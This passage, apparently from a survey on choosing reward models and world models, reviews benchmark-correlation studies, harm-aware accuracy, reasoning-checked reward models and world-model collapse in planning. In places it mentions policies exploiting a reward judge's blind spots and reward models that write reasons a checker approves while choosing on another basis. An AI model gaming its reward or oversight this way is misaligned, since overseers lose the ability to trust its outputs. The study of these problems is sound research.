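The answers to the riddle show that a gold model can itself be wrong. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy gave its highest score to one that called a pothole "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold model scored this answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48. The pothole answer therefore counts as an improvement in the experiment, although most people would say that the sponge is the right answer.

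Gao and colleagues call the gap between labels and what people intend a second source of overoptimization, and say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves this gap out. A gold reward measures how well a proxy copies its labeler, but not how well the labeler's judgments reflect what anyone wants. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly note that a reward trained on an AI judge's preferences inherits the judge's blind spots, which a policy can learn to exploit.

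People's mistakes are often systematic, so flipping a gold model's labels at random does little to make it resemble human raters. Suppose raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one 70 percent of the time. More data would only make the proxy reward confidence more consistently. A larger proxy might learn the preference more precisely, including the topics on which raters are easiest to fool. If an experiment used these raters' judgments as the gold reward, that proxy would get the best score.

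People also disagree with one another, change their minds and sometimes regret their choices, while a gold model always gives the same answer the same score. The experiments are still good evidence about one part of the problem, because a proxy that fails even when the labeler is perfectly consistent and a neural network can represent the true reward has little chance of being reliable with people.

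## Do reward-model test scores predict how trained systems behave?

Training a separate policy with every available reward model would cost too much, so developers usually shortlist reward models by their scores on public benchmarks. In Wen and colleagues' gold-reward experiments, accuracy was a useful but imperfect guide to policy quality, but their reward models were more alike than the ones developers choose among. In correlation studies, researchers train one policy with each of several reward models, measure how good the policies are, and check whether the reward models with higher benchmark scores produced better policies.

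### How benchmarks score reward models

RewardBench, released in 2024, has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. A reward model's score is its accuracy at picking the better response, so random guessing gets 50 percent.

*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by setting one correct response against three incorrect ones, so random scoring gets 25 percent. A reward model with a 90 percent chance of ranking the correct response above each incorrect one would pick it only 73 percent of the time, if these chances are independent. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The 1,865 prompts test factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic and "ties", which are questions with several right answers. For example, if someone asks for a color of the rainbow, a reward model should score "red" and "green"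 about equally and well above any wrong answer.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, which has two parts. One contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The other contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as math and coding problems, and 32 responses to each. Frick and colleagues calculated 12 metrics across 12 domains. Some metrics, such as accuracy, measure how well a reward model judges individual pairs of answers. Others measure how closely its scores reproduce the voters' ranking of the 20 language models that wrote the answers.

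### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues then trained policies with nine reward models, most of which were popular and had done well on RewardBench. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers paired the highest-scoring response with another chosen at random, then trained the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favor the preferred response in each pair. Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which.

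| Reward model | Parameters | Policy's score with voters |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 70 billion | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 8 billion | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 7 billion | 1204 |
| OffsetBias | 8 billion | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 1189 |
| *None (the original Llama)* | | *1178* |
| Skywork-Llama | 8 billion | 1176 |
| Skywork-Gemma | 27 billion | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 20 billion | 1173 |
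| Nemotron-4 | 340 billion | 1172 |

Each score is uncertain by about 10 points. The best policy led the original Llama by 38 points, which means winning about 55 percent of votes. Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement.

Of the 12 metrics, accuracy on the Chatbot Arena votes best predicted the policies' scores, with a correlation of 0.77. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models had almost no correlation with the policies' scores. A reward model can get such a ranking right on average while misjudging many individual answers, and training depends on the individual answers. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' scores.

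The largest reward model came last, and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version. Larger reward models were safer in the gold-reward experiments, but researchers held the training data and method fixed in those experiments. Data and method vary between developers, and those differences can easily outweigh size.

This was a favorable test for the benchmark. Chatbot Arena supplied the benchmark's votes, the final votes and 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts, so the correlation is likely to be lower for a developer whose users want something else. Several of the researchers also helped build the two Athene models, which came first and second. The blind voting makes favoritism in the outcome unlikely, but the benchmark and those two models may still reflect the same ideas about good answers.

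### A good guide to picking answers, a poor one to training

Malik and colleagues studied two uses of reward models, one of which was best-of-16 sampling. The open language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models picked one. The correlation between a reward model's score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, and the average quality of the answers it picked was 0.87. This is a strong result, though picking the best of 16 answers closely resembles the task in RewardBench 2, which is picking the best of four. None of the seven benchmarks tests safety, so the result does not show whether a high safety score leads to safe answers.

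Malik and colleagues trained the same language model by PPO with each of 17 reward models. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very low-scoring reward models gave poor results, but decent ones, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all raised the average to about 60. For each reward model, the researchers counted only the best checkpoint (a saved stage of training), which probably hides some differences, because a policy that improves and then collapses gets the same credit as one that stays good.

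The benchmark was most misleading when the reward model and the policy had different origins. Malik and colleagues found that training often failed to improve the policy when the reward model was not built from the policy's own starting model or a closely related one. Reward models built from Llama 3.1 Instruct worked much worse for training a Tulu policy than their scores suggested, even though the best 8-billion-parameter one scored 72.8, compared with 68.2 for the best one built from Tulu 3 SFT. Training a reward model on different prompts from the policy's also hurt, though less. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend training a reward model from the policy's own base model, using the data and training method of a top reward model.

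It is unclear why origins matter so much. Razin and colleagues showed that a reward model can separate one policy's outputs well but give another's nearly equal scores, which slows the second policy's training. This would fit the results, because the benchmark remained a good guide for best-of-16 sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores. DPO also uses only the order, and in Frick and colleagues' experiment InternLM2-7B worked well for training a Llama policy despite its different origin. The lineage rule may therefore matter mostly for methods such as PPO that use the size of the scores.

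A high score on RewardBench 2 does not guarantee success with DPO either. The reward models that Frick and colleagues used include three of its top scorers: Skywork-Gemma (75.8), Skywork-Llama (73.1) and ArmoRM (66.5). Voters ranked the three resulting policies in the opposite order, although the two Skywork policies were practically tied.

### Is moderate accuracy better than high accuracy?

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) claimed in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that the best language models came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. They trained reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness on a dataset of long answers to factual questions, and saved versions at different stages of training. They then used these versions to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, by PPO. The pattern held for all three qualities and, they report,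 at all three sizes.

The experiment was small, with one dataset of 3,853 training examples, one reward-model architecture, and T5 models of fewer than a billion parameters. The most accurate reward models were right only 69 to 77 percent of the time, so the study provides no evidence about reward models that are right 90 percent of the time.

The way Chen and colleagues measured success is a bigger problem. They graded the policies with three other reward models, which were hardly more accurate than the best ones they were testing:

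| Quality | Least accurate teacher | Most accurate teacher | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49% | 69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64% | 77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44% | 70% | 70.9% |

A grader that is wrong on three pairs in ten may well misrank two policies of similar quality. Chance could also produce much of the pattern. If ten reward models were equally good for training, the most accurate one would produce the best policy only 10 percent of the time, so a best policy trained with a reward model of middling accuracy is weak evidence that higher accuracy made policies worse.

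Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. Razin and colleagues showed that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be slower than training with a less accurate one. Malik and colleagues found that extra accuracy stopped helping PPO once a reward model was decent. But neither result makes moderate accuracy a good target. Frick and colleagues found a clear positive correlation between accuracy and performance after training. And in Razin and colleagues' theory, training slows because the reward model's scores are too close together, which a developer can check directly. Chen and colleagues' data fit that theory only partly: the reward models that worked best for training gave more variable rewards for relevance and completeness but less variable ones for factuality.

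### Harmless and helpful errors

Accuracy may predict training poorly because it counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which mistakes matter in policy-gradient training. In the simplest case they study, each answer gets a push of

current probability × (its score − the policy's average score).

Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and the policy gives them 0.1, 20 and 79.9 percent of the time. The average reward is −0.64, so the mediocre answer gets a push of 0.288 and the best one a push of 0.0016. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, which raises the average to nearly 0.8. The best answer then gets almost no push because it is rare and only slightly above average. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would prevent this, since only the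 best answer would beat the average. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this error can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

| Mistake in the reward model | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | harmful: the policy can learn to give it |
| A bad but common answer gets a middling score | harmful: the policy can get stuck on it |
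| An answer other than the best has a wrong score, but one below the policy's average | harmless: the policy still moves away from it |
| An answer the policy almost never gives has a wrong score | harmless: it has little influence |
| A mediocre but common answer gets a very low score | helpful: the policy can find the best answer sooner |

The fourth row needs care in safety work because the theorem behind it requires the answer's initial probability to shrink exponentially with the length of training. If the score error is 1 and the other constants have simple values, the initial probability must be below about one in a million to keep the policy within 1 percent of the correct one. If training lasts twice as long, the probability must be below one in 24 billion. In the earlier example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, strong optimization raised the share of bad outputs from 0.1 percent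 to 96 percent. A developer who expects to optimize hard should therefore not dismiss errors on rare outputs.

Whether an error in the reward helps training also depends on the policy being trained. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half credit for following it could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success taught both. In other cases, half credit worked and rewarding only full success failed.

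Shang and colleagues used the theory to define harm-aware accuracy, which excuses a misranking if every rejected answer scores below the policy's average. Suppose that average is 0.5 and the reward model gives the preferred answer 0.2. If the rejected answer gets 0.3, the misranking is an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy. If the rejected answer gets 0.7, it is an error under both.

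They tested this with 13 reward models and four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They trained each combination three times with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that needs less compute than PPO, and used ArmoRM as the gold reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the increase in gold reward than ordinary accuracy did, and using it to choose a reward model usually lost less of the possible increase. But the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Giving less weight to answers the policy rarely produces did not consistently help. The trends were similar when a GPT model judged the policies, so ArmoRM's mistakes are probably not the main reason for the weak correlations.

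### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write an explanation before they choose between two answers. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found that such a model can often choose correctly but give a bad reason. In their example, someone has frozen during a presentation, and the better answer is the kinder one. The reward model chooses that answer, but because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such choices may learn to write bullet points.

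Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B, a specialized reward model, with the general language model Qwen3-14B. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, RRM-32B picked the preferred answer 74.7 percent of the time and Qwen3-14B 74.1 percent. They then used each model to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The learned reward rose in both cases, but the policy trained with RRM-32B got much worse on independent tests, while the one trained with Qwen3-14B improved. RRM-32B had given a bad reason for 59 percent of its correct choices, compared with 40 percent for Qwen3-14B.

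Lai and colleagues therefore count a reward model's choice as correct only if its reason is also right. The language model Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons and checked the reward models' reasons against them. This score correlated far better with the policies' average results on eight benchmarks than ordinary accuracy did. The published correlations match those calculated over seven reward models, six built from Qwen3 plus RRM-32B. The last two columns below show the same calculation without RRM-32B.

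| Test data | Choice only, all seven | Choice and reason, all seven | Choice only, without RRM-32B | Choice and reason, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | 0.947 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.382 | 0.924 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 0.220 | 0.963 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

The check on reasons does better in every row, but much of the difference comes from one failed policy. Two of the remaining six reward models were also trained on a similar check, and they produced the best policies at their sizes. The correlation therefore partly reflects the success of Lai and colleagues' training method.

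That method, R-Align, gives a reward model credit during training only when both its choice and its reason are right. For a model with 14 billion parameters, ordinary training raised accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1 to 75.5 percent but also raised the share of bad reasons from 40 to 47 percent. R-Align raised accuracy to 76.3 percent and cut the share of bad reasons to 29 percent. Policies trained with the ordinary reward model averaged 59.4, and those trained with the R-Align model averaged 61.7.

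Overseers may like readable reasons because people can reject a bad one before training starts. But for two of the three datasets, Gemini was given only labels showing which answer was better, and it generated plausible reasons to fit them. In Preference Proxy Evaluations, those labels are people's votes, and the voters may have had other reasons. A reward model could also learn to write reasons that the checker approves while choosing on some other basis, much as the human simulator gives answers that people will believe.

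### Worst domains, different prompts and different people

An average score can hide a weakness in one domain, which a policy may then exploit. Frick and colleagues put the scores for six overlapping categories of prompts, such as math, coding and hard prompts, on a common scale and judged each reward model by its weakest categories. The correlation with the voters' scores rose from 0.77 to 0.80. With only nine reward models, a difference of 0.03 is too small to be meaningful by itself. The same change helped nearly every metric they tried, but all the comparisons used the same nine policies, so they aren't independent evidence. The theory of overoptimization provides good support for looking at the worst domain, and is the main reason to do so.

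Pairwise tests also miss errors in comparing answers to different prompts. Suppose a developer uses a reward model to choose the best two of four answers as training data. The answers to one prompt deserve ratings of 4 and 3, and the model scores them 0.6 and 0.5. The answers to another prompt deserve 2 and 1, and the model scores them 0.9 and 0.8. The model's pairwise accuracy is perfect, but the developer keeps the two worst answers.

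*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tests reward models by using them to select the top 30 percent of a large pool of answers, then averaging people's ratings of the selected answers. The paper compares two ways of training models with 1.7 billion parameters, with five runs of each. The first teaches the model only the differences between answers to the same prompt, while the second also teaches it each prompt's average rating. The first method gave slightly higher pairwise accuracy (76.1 percent compared with 75.3), but the answers its models selected were rated 0.118 points lower on average, on a scale from 0 to 4. This rating gap appeared in all five pairs of runs and with smaller models.

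A developer who only compares answers to the same prompt can ignore this problem. According to Lee and colleagues' theory, learning only the differences is better in some of these cases. It is also unclear how much the problem affects the final system. In a preliminary test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fine-tuned language models on better and worse selections and found no difference.

A reward model that suits the average person can also fail for a particular one. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of answers in which one answer meets a specific user's stated criteria and the other avoids them. Annotators rated both kinds of answer above 4 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but gave the second kind only about 1.5 for meeting the user's criteria. No reward model picked the right answer more than 76 percent of the time. In the main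 test, though, the reward models were not given the user's profile, so they could only score answers by what people generally like.

Ma and colleagues report that scores on their benchmark predict results in best-of-n sampling and PPO better than scores on an earlier personal benchmark do. They judged the policies by the same personal criteria from users that they had used to build the benchmark. This supports making a benchmark resemble its intended use, but it is not evidence that theirs predicts anything else.

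### What a handful of reward models can show

The table gives approximate 95 percent confidence intervals for the main correlations, calculated with the standard formula (Fisher's transformation).

| Study and measure | Reward models | Use | Outcome | Correlation | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues, accuracy | 113 | best-of-16 | seven benchmarks | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Frick and colleagues, accuracy | 9 | DPO | people's votes | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
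| Shang and colleagues, accuracy or harm-aware accuracy | 13 per policy | RLOO | gold reward | below 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.8 for a value of 0.4 |
| Lai and colleagues, choice only, HelpSteer3 | 7 | reinforcement learning | eight benchmarks | 0.37 | −0.5 to 0.9 |
| Lai and colleagues, choice and reason, HelpSteer3 | 7 | reinforcement learning | eight benchmarks | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

The intervals treat the reward models as independent, but many come from the same team or share a base model, so the real uncertainty is larger. Testing seven or nine reward models can show that a measure is probably better than nothing, but not whether it is good enough for choosing between two close candidates.

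Trying many metrics also makes it more likely that one will correlate with the outcome by chance. If 12 independent metrics had no relationship to the outcome, the best of them would still show a correlation of nearly 0.6 on average over nine reward models. Frick and colleagues' metrics overlap, and accuracy was an obvious favorite from the start, so their result is more believable than that figure suggests. It still needs testing on new reward models.

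A high correlation can also be much weaker among the models a developer is considering. Malik and colleagues' 113 reward models ranged from poor to excellent. If a developer's shortlist varied only a third as much in score, and the relationship were otherwise the same, the correlation would fall from 0.87 to about 0.5. This may partly explain why RewardBench failed in Frick and colleagues' study, which used mostly top scorers. Another possible reason, which Malik and colleagues also suspect, is that developers had tuned their models to RewardBench.

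### Choosing a reward model

These results support using benchmarks to discard weak candidates and a small training experiment to choose among the rest:

1. Decide how the system will use the scores. For best-of-n sampling, a benchmark with several answers per prompt is a good guide. For filtering data across prompts, test the quality of the answers the reward model keeps.
2. Drop candidates with low benchmark scores, and ignore differences of a few points among those that remain.
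3. For PPO and similar methods, prefer a reward model built from the policy's own base model. If the best candidate has a different origin, retrain its recipe on that base model.
4. Have people compare answers that the policy itself wrote to prompts from its intended use. Look at the weakest domain, and read the cases where a bad answer scores above the policy's average. If the reward model gives reasons, read those too.
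5. Check that the scores separate the policy's answers clearly enough to train on.
6. Train a policy briefly with each of two or three finalists, more than once if possible. Have people judge the policies blind at several points during training, including late ones, to catch overoptimization.
7. Test the winner on new prompts that played no part in the choice.

The sixth step is the most expensive because it takes about 800 votes to reliably distinguish a policy that wins 55 percent of comparisons from one that wins half. The best policy in Frick and colleagues' experiment had a lead of that size over the original Llama.

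## Experiments on choosing world models

As with reward models, developers can easily test how well a world model predicts, but not how well a system will act on its predictions. In simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, the simulator supplies the true reward, so researchers can measure how much reward a system earns when it acts on each of hundreds or thousands of world models.

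### How a planner uses a world model

A planner searches for actions with good predicted results. In a study of a simulated lunar lander, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, used a planner that can fire the left, right or main engine, or none. The world model predicts both the lander's motion and the reward. At every time step, the planner goes through this procedure:

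1. Draw 384 random sequences of 25 commands.
2. Predict the result of each sequence with the world model, and score it by the total predicted reward minus a penalty for the predicted chance that the flight ends.
3. Keep the best 48 sequences, and draw new ones that resemble them.
4. After four rounds, carry out the first command of the best sequence, observe what happens, and start again.

A landing takes about 380 steps, so the planner compares nearly 600,000 imagined futures in total. Like best-of-n sampling, this search favors options that the model overrates. Developers can also train a policy on imagined episodes, which takes more work in advance but lets the system act without searching.

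The world model's training and the planner have different goals:

- training: maximize Σ ln p(s′ᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ) over the recorded steps
- planning: maximize the total predicted reward over the next steps.

Reward does not appear in the first formula. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem objective mismatch and measured its effects in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

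### Thousands of models for two tasks

Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 world models for cartpole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and 2,400 for half cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They compared each model's log-likelihood on three kinds of test data with the reward a planner earned using that model. On recordings of expert performance, planners tended to earn more with higher-likelihood models, though there were many exceptions. On data that covered all possible situations, likelihood and reward had no clear relationship, probably because such data give a lot of weight to situations a good controller never enters.

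They also tested cartpole models repeatedly during training, with 50 models of each type. Models that predicted a single next state never reached full performance. More flexible models, which predicted a probability distribution, did better at first, but their reward later fell. Their validation loss (the loss on held-out data) was still slowly improving when training ended after 500 epochs. A developer who trained until the validation loss stopped improving would therefore have trained well past the point of highest reward.

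When the training data covered all situations, the model's error on the situations a controller visits began to rise before the reward fell. In a task this simple, better-chosen validation data might have made the problem visible earlier.

In a third experiment, the researchers searched for changes to a cartpole model that would lower the planner's reward but not the likelihood. They changed only the last layer, about 1 percent of the parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood improved slightly. Ordinary training does not search for bad models, but the result shows that a change to a model can nearly halve the reward while barely affecting the validation score.

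### A collapse that validation did not reveal

The lunar-lander study examined whether any test on recorded data could do better. Two people flew the lander 872 times over 180,916 steps, with a mix of clean landings, near misses and crashes. Smolyanskiy and Shock trained world models on these flights for 500 epochs and saved each model every five epochs. The planner then attempted 20 landings with each saved version. A total reward above 200 counts as a perfect landing.

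In the first run, the planner's average, smoothed over seven neighboring versions, peaked at 153 around epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380. The validation loss improved throughout. The researchers repeated the training with the same code and eight random seeds, and five of the runs collapsed.

Among the runs that did not collapse, a better validation loss could even go with worse planning:

| World model | Validation loss late in training (lower is better) | Planner's average reward at the end |
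|---|---|---|
| Seed 777 | 35.98 | 189 |
| Seed 12345 | 34.68 | 158 |
| Seed 12345, with fewer inputs to the reward prediction | 32.75 | 124 |

Two collapsed runs also had lower losses than the seed-777 model. Even the seed did not determine the result. With seed 12345, the planner ended at −32 when training ran on one type of graphics card and at 158 on another. The researchers could not identify which difference during training caused the collapse. A developer therefore cannot test one model and assume that a second one trained the same way will be safe.

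Smolyanskiy and Shock then looked for a warning sign in 27 measurements that need no new flights, such as validation loss and the error in predicted reward over 25 steps. They summarized each measurement in four ways, including its final value and its trend, which gave 108 candidate predictors. They screened these predictors on 17 training runs.

Even if 108 independent quantities had nothing to do with collapse, the best of them would typically show a correlation of about 0.63 over 17 runs. The researchers therefore used a permutation test, which shuffles the outcomes among the runs and records the strongest correlation among the candidates. The resulting thresholds ranged from 0.755 to 0.882, depending on the comparison, and none of the 108 candidates exceeded the threshold for its comparison. The trend in the error of the predicted total reward came out best, with a rank correlation of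 0.82, but on 12 new runs its correlations were −0.17 and −0.09. Twelve runs are enough to reject a predictor as strong as 0.82 but too few to rule out a weak one.

### A withdrawn predictor

Earlier versions of the paper claimed that the Reward Observability Fraction was a predictor, but the researchers withdrew that claim. The fraction measures how much of the reward prediction depends on parts of the model's internal state that upcoming observations could reveal. Its correlation with the planner's reward was −0.71 in the first run but ranged from −0.55 to 0.79 in later runs. A warning rule that the researchers fixed in advance caught two of nine later collapses and raised one false alarm.

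The measure also has a mathematical flaw, because it depends on how the model scales the numbers in its internal state. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, the observations reveal only the first, and the predicted reward depends equally on both. The fraction is then 1/2. If the model stores the first number at three times the scale and adjusts its later calculations to match, every prediction stays the same but the fraction falls to 1/10. Correcting for scale makes the measure more consistent, but Smolyanskiy and Shock have not tested whether the corrected version predicts collapse.

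They suggest that tests on recorded data may be unable to detect the problem because the collapse happens over hundreds of steps under the planner's own commands. A slightly unusual command puts the lander in a slightly unusual position, where the next prediction is worse. They did find one serious error in every model they checked. The penalty for a crash is 100 points, but when a model had to predict a recorded crash 25 steps ahead, the predicted penalty was only 7 to 10. That error cannot explain the collapse by itself, since models that kept working had it too.

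### The chosen policy's score was too high

Smolyanskiy and Shock also trained policies on episodes imagined by nine of the saved world models. For each world model, they tested 20 stages of the policy on the same 100 landings. For comparison, they trained a policy directly in the simulator and selected one of 20 stages in the same way.

| Policy | Score on the landings used to choose it | Score on 100 new landings |
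|---|---|---|
| Trained in the selected world model | 217 | 190 |
| Trained in the simulator | 193 | 184 |

Choosing the best score inflated the first result by 28 points before rounding and the second by 9. Chance alone could explain errors of about this size. If rewards vary by 100 points from one landing to the next, the best of 20 equally good policies with independent errors would score about 19 points too high.

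The inflation affected the paper's conclusion. An earlier version reported that the policy from the world model was better, but on new landings its 6-point lead was well within the noise. The current version reports that the two policies match and that the world model needed about 65 times fewer real steps. Despite the similar averages, the policy from the world model was riskier, scoring below −100 on 5 of the 100 new landings, compared with 1 for the other policy.

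### Choosing with a small number of real trials

If recorded data cannot identify the best model, developers can try some of the candidates in the real environment, but each trial takes time and may do damage. *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (Yang, Hung and colleagues, 2025) introduced BOMS, a method that chooses which candidates to try.

In the first experiments, which had 150 candidate models per task, two common selection methods sometimes chose poor models. On one dataset for a simulated walking robot, the best candidate led to a reward of 4,002, while the one with the lowest validation loss led to 39. Off-policy evaluation, which uses recorded data to estimate how a new policy would perform, chose a candidate for the walker that led to a reward of 3,618. On a dataset for a hopping robot, however, it chose one that led to 495, when the best led to 2,073.

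BOMS works as follows:

1. Pick a candidate at random and train a policy with it.
2. Run the policy in the real environment for a few episodes, and record the average reward.
3. Measure how much the tested model's predictions differ from those of every other candidate.
4. Estimate the reward of each untested candidate, assuming that models with similar predictions lead to similar rewards.
5. Test the candidate with the highest estimate plus a bonus for uncertainty.
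6. Repeat until the trials run out, then return the model with the best measured reward.

The distance in the third step is the average of

‖difference in predicted next state‖ + α × |difference in predicted reward|,

calculated on 1,000 recorded situations with the actions that the tested policy would take. A distance d becomes a similarity of exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades.

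Suppose BOMS has tested one model, which scored 1 on a scale where 0 is the starting guess for every candidate. Candidate B is ℓ/2 away from the tested model, so its similarity is 0.88 and its estimated score is also 0.88, with an uncertainty of 0.47. Candidate C is 2ℓ away, so its estimated score is only 0.14, with an uncertainty of 0.99. If the bonus added to each estimate equals the uncertainty, BOMS tests B next (1.35 to 1.13). If the bonus is twice the uncertainty, it tests C (2.12 to 1.82).

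Yang and colleagues averaged the regret over nine datasets for three simulated robots. They scaled it so that 0 means choosing the best candidate and 100 means earning no reward.

| Method | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | 46.5 |
| Off-policy evaluation | 42.2 |
| BOMS, 5 rounds | 27.7 |
| BOMS, 10 rounds | 22.2 |
| BOMS, 20 rounds | 15.7 |

Five rounds of BOMS used real interaction equal to 1 to 2.5 percent of the recorded data, so 20 rounds used up to about 10 percent. BOMS also did better than testing candidates at random. However, across these nine datasets and three for a robot hand, at least one of the two methods without real trials did better than BOMS on five datasets after 5 rounds, and on two after 20.

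BOMS does not make the trials safe. Yang and colleagues suggest adding limits on what a policy may do, rules for stopping early, or a cautious backup policy. A developer should also retest the final choice on new episodes.

### Penalties for uncertainty

A developer can also make a policy avoid situations where the world model may be wrong. MOPO, the method that supplied the BOMS candidates, trains a policy on

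predicted reward − λ × u(s, a),

where u(s, a) measures uncertainty about the result of an action, for example by how much several models disagree.

Suppose a delivery robot's model predicts a reward of 10 for crossing a lawn and 8 for staying on the sidewalk, with uncertainties of 4 and 0.5. If λ is 1, the penalized rewards are 6 and 7.5, and the robot stays on the sidewalk. If λ is 0.5, they are 8 and 7.75, and it crosses the lawn. Choosing λ is therefore another selection problem for the developer.

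The penalty does not remove the need to choose a good model. Yang and colleagues used it to train both the walking-robot policy that earned 4,002 and the one that earned 39. The models in an ensemble can also make the same mistake, as researchers found with reward models. And a policy can fail even when there are no errors in the dynamics to penalize. Smolyanskiy and Shock cite work by Sims and colleagues showing that a policy can collapse with an exact model of the environment's dynamics if its imagined episodes stop too early.

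### Training for value

Developers can instead focus the world model's training on what matters for decisions. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that value-aware training weights each prediction error by its effect on estimated value. Value equivalence is the exact version of this idea.

In a cartpole experiment, Lambert and colleagues gave each training example a weight that shrank exponentially with its distance from an expert's path. This improved planning when there were few training examples, but the results became more variable with more data. The method also needs a good path in advance, which is often what the developer wants the planner to find. In a related test, the planner did worse when all the training data lay very close to the expert's path, because it could not recover after straying. Lambert and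 colleagues note that training a model directly on the task reward would remove the mismatch in theory, but such methods have been hard to scale to complex systems.

### Predicting the reward directly

In *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that write machine-learning programs and have to decide which ones are worth running, since a run can take hours. They propose a World Reward Model, which learns from programs that have already run to estimate which program will score higher. Unlike a world model, it doesn't predict how each program will run.

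Their main argument is that a prediction adds no evidence, because the world model computes it from the task and the program, which the agent already has. They prove that a system that predicts the program's run before choosing can never beat the best possible direct choice from the same inputs. But the theorem is about the best possible system, and a real network may choose better if it works through the likely events first, just as people do long division more reliably on paper.

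They also construct a case in which fitting a world model by likelihood always leads to the wrong choice. Each program produces a log of 11 entries, each 0 or 1. One entry records success or failure, and the other ten are irrelevant. The world model is too simple to treat the entries separately, so it fits one rate to all of them.

| Program | True chance of success | Rate of 1s in irrelevant entries | Fitted rate |
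|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.85 |

The fitted model ranks B first, which lowers expected reward by 0.5. The same simple model, fitted only to the success entry, would rank A first. In this example, more detailed logs make the choice worse because they contain more irrelevant entries to fit.

Lee and colleagues trained ForeCritic, a World Reward Model with 9 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs of programs. On 12,438 other pairs, it picked the better program 79.4 percent of the time, up from 54.5 percent before this training. General-purpose language models were right 53 to 62 percent of the time. When ForeCritic had seen neither program during training, it was right 71.5 percent of the time. All 26 tasks appeared in the training data, so these results do not show how well it would do on a new kind of task.

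ForeCritic also replaced most runs of the programs in two agents, AIDE and ML-Master, and a language model that judged the programs in a third, ForeAgent. The table gives the average score over ten tasks, including results with Jev, a fast selector that is right on only 56 percent of pairs.

| Agent | Original | With ForeCritic | With Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.499 |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.609 | 0.484 |
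| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.607 | 0.472 |

ForeCritic made the agents 4.4 to 7.5 times faster. But each result comes from one run per task, so small differences in score mean little. The experiments also do not isolate the benefit of predicting reward directly, because ForeCritic learned from thousands of real results and the general-purpose models did not. Lee and colleagues did not train a world model on the same results for comparison.

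Picking the likely winner can also be the wrong goal. In one of their examples, one program always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.61 with 51 percent probability and 0 otherwise. The second wins more often, but its average score is only 0.31. A developer who cares about rare, severe failures needs a model that predicts how much an action will gain or lose.

The main drawback for oversight is that a direct predictor gives people no expected consequences to inspect. Lee and colleagues recommend running the chosen program as a check and sending uncertain decisions to a person. ForeCritic's confidence is useful for identifying those decisions. Its confidence was at least 90 percent for 38 percent of pairs, and it was right on 95 percent of those.

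### Choosing settings for a water-treatment plant

Some uses of a world model require only that it rank the options correctly. In *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used recordings from a water-treatment plant in Alberta, Canada, to try to choose the learning rate that would work best for a system that predicts the plant's sensor readings and keeps learning after it is put into use. The learning rate controls how much the system changes with each new observation.

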